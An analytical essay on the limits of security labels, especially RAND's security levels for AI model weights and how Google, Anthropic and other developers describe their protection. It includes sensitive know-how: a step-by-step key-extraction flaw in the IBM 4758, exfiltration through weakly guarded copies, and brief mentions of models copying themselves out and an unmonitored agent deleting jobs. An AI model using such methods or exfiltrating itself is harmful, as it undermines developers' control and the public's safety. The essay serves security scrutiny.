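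The accusations come from one anonymous source, and Delve's explanation is plausible for similar wording, but it would be a poor defence of identical testing. In May the AICPA told the accountants who review one another's firms to compare several SOC 2 reports from the same firm, often about five. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures may fail the profession's standards, because an examination is supposed to respond to each client's risks. The guidance does not name Delve.

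If the allegations are true, many companies accepted these reports from their suppliers without noticing anything wrong. Buyers who only needed the document would have done this, but so would buyers who trusted the accountant's signature and had no way to check it. The reports may protect both kinds of buyer less than they think. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. An employee who approved the supplier can still cite the report to defend that decision, even if it doesn't protect the employer.

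### From shoppers to professional buyers

The experiments on misunderstanding tested students and consumers, who had a few moments to look at a picture. Government agencies and banks have specialists, time and the right to ask for documents, and some use them. Jeff Cook, an accountant at the audit firm Fortreum, told the Journal of Accountancy that a SOC 2 report is worthless if a business partner rejects it, which implies that some partners read these reports. We therefore can't use the 15% who recognised a fake seal to estimate how many procurement officers misread "EAL4+".

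Professionals do misread labels, but the evidence is anecdotal. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes one panelist on systems that evaluators had approved at C2: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". C2 was an old Defense Department class whose requirements later carried over into Microsoft's Windows evaluations. The users of C2 ratings were largely government departments and their suppliers.

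Professional buyers find security almost as hard to observe as other buyers do. Banks bought the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device for storing cryptographic keys, which had FIPS 140 validation at Level 4, the highest level. The testing laboratory had examined the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that ran on top and was supposed to ensure that no single person could extract a bank's most sensitive keys.

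Murdoch and colleagues describe how that program failed. The device protected important keys with triple-DES, an encryption method that uses a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves. For compatibility with older equipment, it also handled single 56-bit keys, which are short enough to find by trying every possibility. An attacker could have the device generate two of these short keys, find both by brute force (a search that took two days in 2001), and join them as the halves of a 112-bit key, because the program did not check that the halves belonged together. The device would then export its other keys encrypted under a key the attacker knew.

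A bank's specialists could have learned from the public documents that the evaluation didn't cover the program, but they would have needed someone to test the program to learn that it was flawed.

Professionals have a stronger need for a document than shoppers do, because shoppers don't have to justify buying a smart television to anyone. This need also means that the person who misreads the label may not be the buyer. A procurement officer may know exactly what a certificate covers but include only its name in a tender summary or a report to the board. A manager who sees "EAL4+" or "SOC 2 certified" there doesn't have the Security Target or auditor's opinion, and knows about as much as the students did when they looked at the seals.

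## What the RAND security levels for model weights define

Like buyers of firewalls, people who want to know how well an AI developer protects its models cannot inspect the protection themselves. Much of the concern is about model weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposes a five-level scale for the security of weights, intended to give developers and policymakers a shared understanding of what a given set of security measures would achieve.

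Weights are worth stealing because producing them costs far more than using them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The RAND (2024) report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A RAND level therefore doesn't show whether users can get a model to misbehave or whether an intruder could tamper with it. It also doesn't apply to models whose weights the developer has already published.

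### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. These include exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees, placing a spy among job candidates and, in the most extreme case, a military takeover. They looked for real cases of each vector. Where they found no public case, they included the vector if several experts knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely. Some attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

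They then sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by "operational capacity". A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

| Class | Comparable operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
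| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major infrastructure; the insider already has access |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

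Experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic security. Nevo and colleagues used these scores to decide which security level a countermeasure belongs to. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, its countermeasure first appears at level 4. According to the main text, eight vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

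The scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, physical intrusion and what states can do, so the upper part of the scale reflects less agreement.

### Five levels, with hedges

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. RAND's wording is cautious throughout:

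| Level | What a system at this level does | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reporting bugs |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | An insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
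| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state-level attackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest attackers | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A system can meet any of these definitions and still have its weights stolen. RAND does not put a number on "likely", and the chance of a theft grows with the number of attempts. If a system has a 90% chance of defeating each of ten independent operations, its chance of defeating all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they would spread these over many targets.

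The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since it requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop an attack. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Unlike a Common Criteria EAL, a RAND level describes resistance to attack, but it doesn't grade how thoroughly anyone has checked that resistance. The label "SL3" is the same whether a developer filled in a spreadsheet or paid skilled attackers to spend months trying to steal the weights.

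### Goals and benchmarks

Each RAND security level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal is to stop a particular kind of attacker, and the benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimates are the minimum for doing so.

The goal of SL3 is to stop criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled employees. Its benchmark starts with everything on the lists for SL1 and SL2. The developer must also:

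- keep the weights in centrally managed storage, on devices used for nothing else
- let authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder
- control sensitive actions strictly, for example by requiring several people to approve them
- monitor those actions, both by hand and automatically
- place honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder
- pay an elite outside team to attack the system, with access to its design and code

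The SL3 list also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which defence contractors must meet for CMMC Level 2, and eventually the measures required for CMMC Level 3.

Nevo and colleagues write that RAND's security levels "are not meant to be used as a standard" and that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They wanted to inform security teams' decisions without replacing them, and they expected to correct the lists over time. But the benchmarks resemble a standard, with numbered levels and long tables of measures. RAND compared them with other frameworks and placed them towards the prescriptive end, where it also put FIPS 140-3. It acknowledged that an organisation using a prescriptive framework may attend to the list and neglect its own particular needs. A developer that cites "SL3" gives the level without the warning, much as "EAL4+" omits the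 Security Target.

A developer can reach a security level's goal without meeting its benchmark. For example, a developer that keeps its weights on an isolated network accessible only to five carefully supervised people might well stop criminals and insiders without honeypots or the bug-reporting rewards on the SL2 list. RAND allows for this, and distinguishes an organisation that consistently falls short of a benchmark from one that achieves similar results "in a slightly different way".

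Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 list should be slightly more demanding. If they were right, a developer could complete the list and still have a gap that a criminal group could use. An attacker might also imitate the model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. RAND counts this as an attack vector, and its experts were very unsure how well many of the AI-specific defences work.

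The gap between goal and benchmark is probably wider at the highest security levels. Some experts believed the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including states, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### "We meet SL3"

A developer that says "we meet SL3" may therefore be describing a list of measures or predicting how an attack would turn out. An outsider with enough access could check the list, but the prediction is harder to check because the developer may not have noticed a theft. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay hidden for years. A failed attack by a good outside team is better evidence than the lack of a known theft, though only for the routes the team tried.

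The claim "We meet SL3" also does not specify which copies of the weights it covers. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A developer might guard its master copy very well but serve customers from hundreds of machines with weaker protection. The claim would then be true of the master copy, but a thief would target the other machines. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as an attack vector and warns that one such copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

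Since 2026 the label has been ambiguous in another way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are harder to protect than weights because they are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The group therefore renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and called the new ones ISL1 to ISL5. In their example, a developer aims for both WSL4 and ISL2. If that developer said only that it was "at SL4", a customer could easily think its research secrets were equally protected.

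A security claim also needs a date. The experts scored the feasibility of attacks by what attackers could do at the time, and RAND expected new tools to put some attacks within reach of weaker groups. A system that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one now, even if the developer has changed nothing.

An SL3 claim is easiest to overstate on insider threats. The definition of SL3 includes insiders, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, so a developer that excludes some of its own employees from its claim is claiming less than the SL3 goal. Even the full goal is limited on insiders, because the insider in OC3 has much less money and expertise than the outside groups in that class. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would have the service's resources, which fits OC4 better.

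The security of model weights depends heavily on how many people can access them. Some experts told RAND that weights could not be secure unless that number fell drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. A developer gives readers more information by reporting this number along with its security level.

Finally, RAND issues no certificates for its levels and has not set up a scheme for assessing developers against them. It calls judging real systems against the levels "a challenging and even controversial task". The benchmarks do call for outsiders, as reviewers at SL2 and as attackers at SL3, but these outsiders work for the developer, and the developer decides what level to announce.

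A developer with defence contracts might have a CMMC certificate, which is an official outside check of one item on the SL3 list, the NIST requirements. That certificate would cover the systems that handle the government's information, which may not be the systems that hold the weights.

### SL3 in a template for Europe's code

The scale also appears in documents that developers may copy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign. Under the template, the imaginary developer must meet "the RAND SL3 security goal" before building a model that can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

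METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this pairing of capabilities and protections, and that the protections may not be sufficient. So a developer that signs the Code, or says it follows it, has not committed to SL3. In METR's summary, the developer must protect unreleased weights with measures such as encryption, limits on unmonitored access and defences against insiders. The duty applies only to models at least as capable as some model whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker one.

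The wording in METR's template is more precise than most because it states the goal as well as the level, but it can still mislead. It describes the SL3 goal as preventing theft "by most malicious attackers", which a hurried reader could take for "the most malicious attackers", the state agencies that SL3 is not meant to stop. "Prevent" is also stronger than RAND's "likely thwart".

### The SL5 Standard

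Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers among its participants. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

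The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It covers only the requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. This gives an assessor much more detail to check against than RAND's short labels do.

Under the draft, a developer runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still cannot get the weights out in time for them to be useful. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to copy out. The draft does not specify the limit. The method works only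 if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for ordinary work.

The physical rules come from the US intelligence agencies' standards for secure rooms. They ban wireless devices and require shielding against radio emissions and at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues also treat the AI model as an insider that might try to copy itself to outside systems, but they have not yet written measures specific to that threat.

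The draft's definition of SL5 is slightly stronger than RAND's. RAND's SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority operations against it, while the draft's "could plausibly thwart" them. The change may be unintentional, but a developer that quoted the draft would be claiming more than RAND's definition supports.

A developer could also mislead people by truthfully announcing that it meets the draft SL5 Standard, version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security frameworks, so a developer could meet the draft and still be well short of SL5.

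The draft relies largely on the developer to prove conformance. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The doubt is fair, since LOGZONE and MORSECORP also assessed themselves, and against a much easier set of requirements.

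Personnel checks raise the same problem. The draft replaces government security clearances with a "SenL-5 clearance", which the company grants after doing its own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that adequate checks may need government help. People outside the company may assume that a "clearance" involved a government investigation.

The clearest exception to self-certification is the equipment that encrypts traffic between facilities. It must use modules validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, so a developer would have certificate numbers that customers could look up if they had access to them. As with the encrypted USB drives, the certificates would cover the modules but not how the developer uses them.

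## How AI developers describe their weight-security level

RAND doesn't certify anyone, so each AI developer describes its own weight security. Google uses RAND's numbers, while Anthropic has its own scale with levels that look like RAND's. Both companies describe their security more carefully than the sellers of firewalls and USB drives do, but most of their qualifications are in footnotes and appendices, which people who repeat the number tend to leave out.

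### Google's borrowed numbers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model becomes dangerous without extra precautions, and recommends a security level for the weights of a model that reaches each one.

| If a model can... | Recommended level | Google's reason for stopping there |
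|---|---|---|
| Help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Those people are unlikely to be able to steal weights as RAND's OC3 attackers could |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | Defenders can automate too, and higher security would slow innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has other defences |
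| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | Much of the speed-up would come from whole systems, not the weights alone |
| Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | 4 | None, but the whole field would have to adopt the level |

Google says its numbers indicate "security goals/principles in line with the corresponding level" on RAND's scale. In a footnote, it says that level N means controls "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL N", and that the comparison covers RAND's goals (the attackers a level should stop) but not its benchmarks (the measures RAND suggests for stopping them). "In line with" and "generally aligned" are approximate, and Google doesn't say how far a system can fall short of the RAND goal before the number stops applying.

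There is a good case that this wording is candid. RAND asked readers not to treat its benchmarks as a compliance regime, and Google quotes that request in the footnote. If Google had written "we meet SL3", many readers would have assumed that it had completed RAND's list, or even that somebody had checked. Instead, Google disclaims the list and cites the pages of the RAND report that describe the goals. Working towards a goal also lets a security team use better measures than RAND thought of in 2024. Publishing a company's exact defences would help thieves.

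Google kept the half of the RAND level that is harder to check, which is the forecast about attackers. RAND's warning about its lists doesn't make that forecast any easier to test. Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments, but the company's rules do not require anyone outside it to judge which level a system has reached.

Google also intends its levels to prevent unauthorised modification of the weights as well as theft, whereas RAND considered only theft, copying and imitation. Theft and modification need different defences. A limit on outgoing traffic hinders a thief, who has to move terabytes of data out of the building, but not a saboteur who alters the weights in place. "Level 3" therefore has no agreed meaning for tampering. Google acknowledges a similar mismatch for models that speed up AI research. It says that RAND's framework was not specifically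 designed for that case, but that it uses the framework as the most useful reference available.

The numbers in the table are recommendations to the whole industry and do not describe the current security of any Google model. Google says only that its security "may commonly exceed" them. Even well-informed readers can miss this distinction. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, gets most of the details right, but its opening summary says that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks", whereas Google uses the word "recommend". Marketing can't have caused the mistake, because the reviewer notes that this was the only version of the framework Google published without a press release.

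Google words its main text less cautiously than its footnote. A few lines earlier, it writes that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations", but it doesn't name an attacker, a system or a date.

### "Security Level 2+"

Until this version, Google recommended level 2 for models open to dangerous misuse. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which does not exist on RAND's scale. Google takes RAND's SL2 as the baseline and adds measures meant to address "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors".

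Those are almost the same attackers as in RAND's SL3, whose goal is to stop crime syndicates and insiders. A reader who knows RAND's scale could therefore easily credit 2+ with most of SL3, even though a measure designed to address a threat may not stop it. Google's reasoning about weapons suggests that 2+ provides less than that. Google justifies stopping at 2+ partly by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model probably could not mount a theft at the level of OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. This argument leaves out a more capable thief who sells or leaks the weights to them, although Google does say that a leak could be highly damaging.

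The extra measures "may include, for example":

- staff dedicated to insider risk
- background and identity checks for people with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including the most persistent hacking groups
- an active search for intruders and an incident team available at all hours

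All of these are worth having, but because of the word "may", a system could be at 2+ with four of them, or with others that are not on the list. The test attacks are also easy to misread. Google proposes to simulate advanced hackers, which shows that it takes them seriously, but it does not require the defences to withstand the simulated attacks.

Google says that level 3, the next level up, may include further measures "designed to prevent unilateral access". If these first appear at level 3, then at 2+ a single employee might still be able to reach the weights without anyone else's approval, which is the most obvious opportunity for a dishonest insider. Google may well have such controls already, since it says that its security can exceed the recommended level, but readers can't determine this from the label.

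The plus sign in "EAL4+" is also vague, but it refers to a named component with a published definition and an evaluator's verdict, so a determined buyer can find out what it means. For Google's plus sign, a buyer can look up only the list of examples. Google also expects the measures behind each level to "evolve substantially", so 2+ in 2027 could involve different protections from 2+ in 2026.

The GovAI reviewer welcomed the new level as a real improvement, especially against insider threats. That seems right, because Google had previously recommended plain level 2 and the new level adds to it, though vaguely. The reviewer criticized the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google says that it may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information.

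### "Or we otherwise assess"

Google will treat the risk from a dangerous model as acceptable if, among other things, the protection of its weights reaches the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It might judge security adequate because the existing protections match or exceed those on other models with similar capabilities, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google gives these only as examples, so it could rely on other reasons too.

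Google has a sensible argument for the comparison with other models. If a competitor's equally capable model is poorly guarded, a thief will steal that one, and expensive protection for Google's model will not keep the thief from getting the capability. Google says several times that its recommendations will have limited social value unless the whole industry follows them.

The clause could still let the industry stay at its current security level. Suppose two developers have models that call for level 3, but both protect them at level 2. Under a rule like Google's, each could judge its security adequate because it matches the other's, without breaking its own rules. Google also can't inspect a competitor's security any better than a customer can, so it would have to rely on the competitor's public description. One developer's inflated label could therefore give another a reason to do less.

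The claim "Google follows its Frontier Safety Framework" can be true even when a model's weights are secured below the recommended level. Google deserves some credit for writing this exception down. Many companies would make the same judgment in private, and readers would never know about the exception.

### ASL-3 is not SL3

Anthropic sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These differ from RAND's security levels, though readers who know RAND's SL3 may assume that ASL-3 is the same thing. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before RAND's 2024 report, so it did not copy the number. ASLs also cover more than security. ASL-3 includes filters to stop users from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, as well as measures to protect the weights.

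Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the aim of ASL-3's weight-security part as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic then lists the attackers this aim excludes. The table compares the aim's scope with that of RAND's goal for SL3.

| Attacker | ASL-3 | RAND's SL3 goal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists, corporate spies | Included | Included |
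| Insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Included | Included |
| Insiders who have that access or can request it | Excluded | Included |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | Excluded | Probably excluded, as closer to OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target the company | Excluded | Excluded |

ASL-3 has roughly the same goal as SL3 against outsiders, but it treats insiders differently. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3. The phrase suggests trained spies, but a footnote defines it by access rather than sophistication. It covers any insider who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher with a grudge and the right permissions would count, while RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a senior member of the research team.

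Anthropic has some protection against these people. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and systems log and monitor activity. Its formal claim is therefore narrower than its defences, which is unusual among the labels discussed so far. But a customer who hears "ASL-3" and thinks of SL3 will wrongly believe that Anthropic claims to stop a thief on its research staff.

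The phrase "most attackers" can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 groups would like to steal a frontier model, and 30 of them are state programmes or equally capable groups. A system that stopped the other 970 would stop 97% of attackers. But the 30 have the most money and skill, and they might make most of the attempts that have any chance of success. Someone assessing whether a foreign government could steal the model learns almost nothing from the 97% figure.

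### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard used to cover more insiders. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote so that the standard excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Before that, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) calls version 2.2 "a minor revision".

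Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. It called the step a precaution because it had not established that the model needed the standard but could not rule it out. Anthropic wrote that the security measures protected the weights "against non-state threat actors" and that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The revision was short but had a significant effect. If "sophisticated" meant in 2025 what Anthropic said it meant in 2026, then until 13 May the standard required protection against an employee with access who planned to sell the weights for private gain, and from 14 May it did not. The ASL-3 label therefore stood for less protection when Anthropic announced that it was in force than it had a fortnight earlier.

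The public record fits two explanations. Anthropic may have realised that it could not honestly claim to stop insiders with access, and corrected the promise before relying on it. Or it may have trimmed the promise because the model was ready before the security was. Both may be true. A company in that position can only delay the model, narrow the claim or make a false one. Narrowing the claim was better than making a false one, but it resembles how some Common Criteria vendors responded when evaluators found flaws in a feature. They removed the feature from the evaluation and kept the grade. Anthropic at least published the old and new texts with the changes marked.

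ASL-3 changed again in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Earlier versions had defined the standard by both a goal and a list of required controls. Anthropic dropped the lists as "overly rigid" but kept the name because it was "descriptively useful". Much like Google's numbered levels, ASL-3 now stands for a goal, with no fixed list of controls that an outsider could check it against.

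Readers who want to compare Anthropic's controls over time have two lists, neither of them binding. In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3, which included honeypots containing fake model weights, sweeps of its offices for listening devices and attacks by outside testers. The February 2026 report lists ten "notable" controls, and none of those three is among them. Since the list covers only notable controls, Anthropic may well have all three in place, but under the old requirement readers would know.

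The ten controls are specific. Besides approval by a second person, they include:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- a rule that only pre-approved software runs on employees' devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials

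No single RAND level accurately describes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. It falls short of SL3's goal on insider threats, but its limits on outgoing data are a step towards the hardware limits that RAND's benchmarks introduce only at SL4. Anthropic's limits are network restrictions, so they may be easier to get around than hardware ones.

### Whose machines?

Critics have also argued publicly that Anthropic did not meet even the narrowed standard, largely because of its partners. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so the weights may be on machines that belong to those companies and are run by people Anthropic does not employ. Corporate espionage is within the scope of ASL-3, so a dishonest employee of a cloud company should count as an attacker the standard is meant to stop.

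In an online reply, an Anthropic employee said their impression was that the company was highly protected against the groups in scope and broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard. The employee took the scope to include partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the scope as a security incident. They also stressed that the judgment was not theirs to make and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

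The reply helps explain what the standard covers, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic met it, because it is a personal impression from someone who said they lacked detailed knowledge of the point in dispute. The critics could not inspect the cloud companies' data centres. An independent assessor could have settled the matter by examining a sample of those data centres, but without one, both sides were arguing about how to read a policy.

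The dispute resembles the one over the encrypted USB drives, where the laboratory had tested a chip but the weakness was in software outside it. A developer's claim about its weights can be true of its own systems without being true of a copy on someone else's. The February report says that Anthropic restricts cloud storage so that weights cannot leave its "security perimeter", but a customer would need to know whether that perimeter includes the partners' machines and staff.

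### Two risk reports

In the February report, Anthropic plainly acknowledged the limits of ASL-3, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Elsewhere in the same appendix, Anthropic says that it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. This is a looser claim than "SOC 2 certified", and more honest in one respect, because it is unlikely to be mistaken for a claim of certification. But unlike a certificate, alignment has no issuer, date or scope. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, so it may be claiming less than it could. Readers who want to rely on any of the three standards would need to get the certificate or the accountant's report and check whether it covers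 the systems that hold the weights.

The second edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers events up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, reports the same ten controls and the same exclusions. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods. It expects this to get harder because it is renting computing power from more providers, some with less mature security, and because attackers are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model through its public service.

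Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because the company gains little by understating it. Its statement about other developers is plausible, but Anthropic has no inside access to their systems.

According to the blogger, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. The motive is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether "two-party approval for weight access" has an important exception or none. Disclosing that caveats exist is better than hiding them entirely, but a claim with redacted caveats can't support much confidence. An assessor who read the full text and published a judgment on whether the caveats mattered would solve most of the problem. Under version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review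 of a risk report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not request one for the August edition.

The same commentator objected that the weights were still only at ASL-3 although Anthropic now had an unreleased model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its strongest released one. This is a good objection, because the label stayed the same from May 2025 to August 2026 while the models it covered became far more capable and more worth stealing. RAND's levels have the same weakness, since they grade the defence and not the value of what it protects.

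Two incidents in the August report bear on how far to trust a developer's own account of its safeguards. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release. They did not get the weights, so the weight-security claim was not false, but a customer who took ASL-3 as a general security rating would have been surprised.

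The other incident involved the misuse filters, which are also part of ASL-3. From May 2025 until April 2026, around 50,000 contractors who rated the model's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse among those its search flagged. For nearly a year, however, it did not know that part of the standard it was trying to apply was missing. Nothing suggests the weight controls failed in the same way, but a developer that assesses its own controls can miss a failure, and Anthropic disclosed this one only because it eventually found it.

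Weight security now has to protect against the model itself, a threat neither scale was designed for. Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that restrain its own AI agents, and Google says its security measures also guard against a model copying itself out. An agent working inside a developer's systems resembles an insider with access, and ASL-3 excludes human insiders with access. In an incident the blogger describes, unmonitored agents ran on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic added controls afterwards. It is unclear whether ASL-3 covers such agents, and a developer that cites a level as protection against them should say what the level means in that case.

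### Other developers, and vendors

Other large developers described their security in frameworks they published in 2025, mostly without RAND's numbers. Microsoft came closest to SL3. For models with high-risk capabilities, it promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is nearly RAND's definition. Readers can understand that goal without looking anything up. It is also more ambitious on insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3, so a ranking based on wording alone would put Microsoft ahead, but it would compare only what the two companies had promised.

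xAI stated that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Where Google describes a recommendation and Microsoft a requirement, xAI was describing a result. It named the attacker, which is useful, but "sufficient to prevent" is much stronger than RAND's "can likely thwart", and it would be hard to defend without strong evidence from outside.

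Meta promised to prevent theft of models in its most dangerous category as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This promise is hard to exaggerate because it guarantees no particular outcome, and Meta could hardly break it, since Meta would decide what was practicable.

OpenAI required "High" security controls for models with "High" capability, using the same word for how dangerous a model is and how well the company guards it. A reader who sees "High" in a summary has to work out which is meant. The framework listed the kinds of controls that "High" security involved, but the label alone does not specify what kind of attacker the controls are meant to stop. According to the GovAI reviewer, OpenAI and Anthropic have both since published separate documents meant to satisfy new laws, so a company may now describe its security in two places with different wording.

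Data-centre operators and security firms could easily sell RAND levels as a product feature, as software companies did with CMMC. No well-known product seems to be on sale yet as "SL4" or "SL5-ready". If one appears, buyers should be sceptical, because a RAND level describes how well a whole organisation, including its staff, buildings and computers, would resist a class of attacker. A locked server rack or an encryption chip could help a developer work towards SL4, but neither could be at SL4 itself, just as a software package can't hold a CMMC status. The label "SL5-ready" would be worse, because the SL5 Standard is still a preliminary draft that covers only part of what SL5 requires.

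### Estimates from outside

Outsiders sometimes put the leading developers at about SL3, but *AI 2027*, a widely read forecasting scenario published in April 2025, gave a lower estimate. It placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3, with little prospect of defending against states. *AI 2027* based this estimate on what was typical of a fast-growing technology firm with a few thousand employees, not on an audit of a real company.

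That is a reasonable way to guess, and RAND's experts did something similar when they scored attacks against an average technology company. But the guess can easily be wrong about a particular developer, which may have hired an excellent security team or left old copies of its weights on a research server.

The developers' own documents are much better evidence of which levels they haven't reached than of which they have. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop state attackers with new methods. Because this admission is against Anthropic's interest, it is good evidence that the company is below SL4. The evidence that a company has reached SL3 is mainly its own account of its controls and goals, and Anthropic's scope leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 includes. Describing Anthropic as "about SL3" is therefore too generous if it means RAND's full goal,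 but roughly right if it means protection against outside attackers only. Google's framework shows which level the company thinks appropriate for a model, but almost nothing about the level it has.

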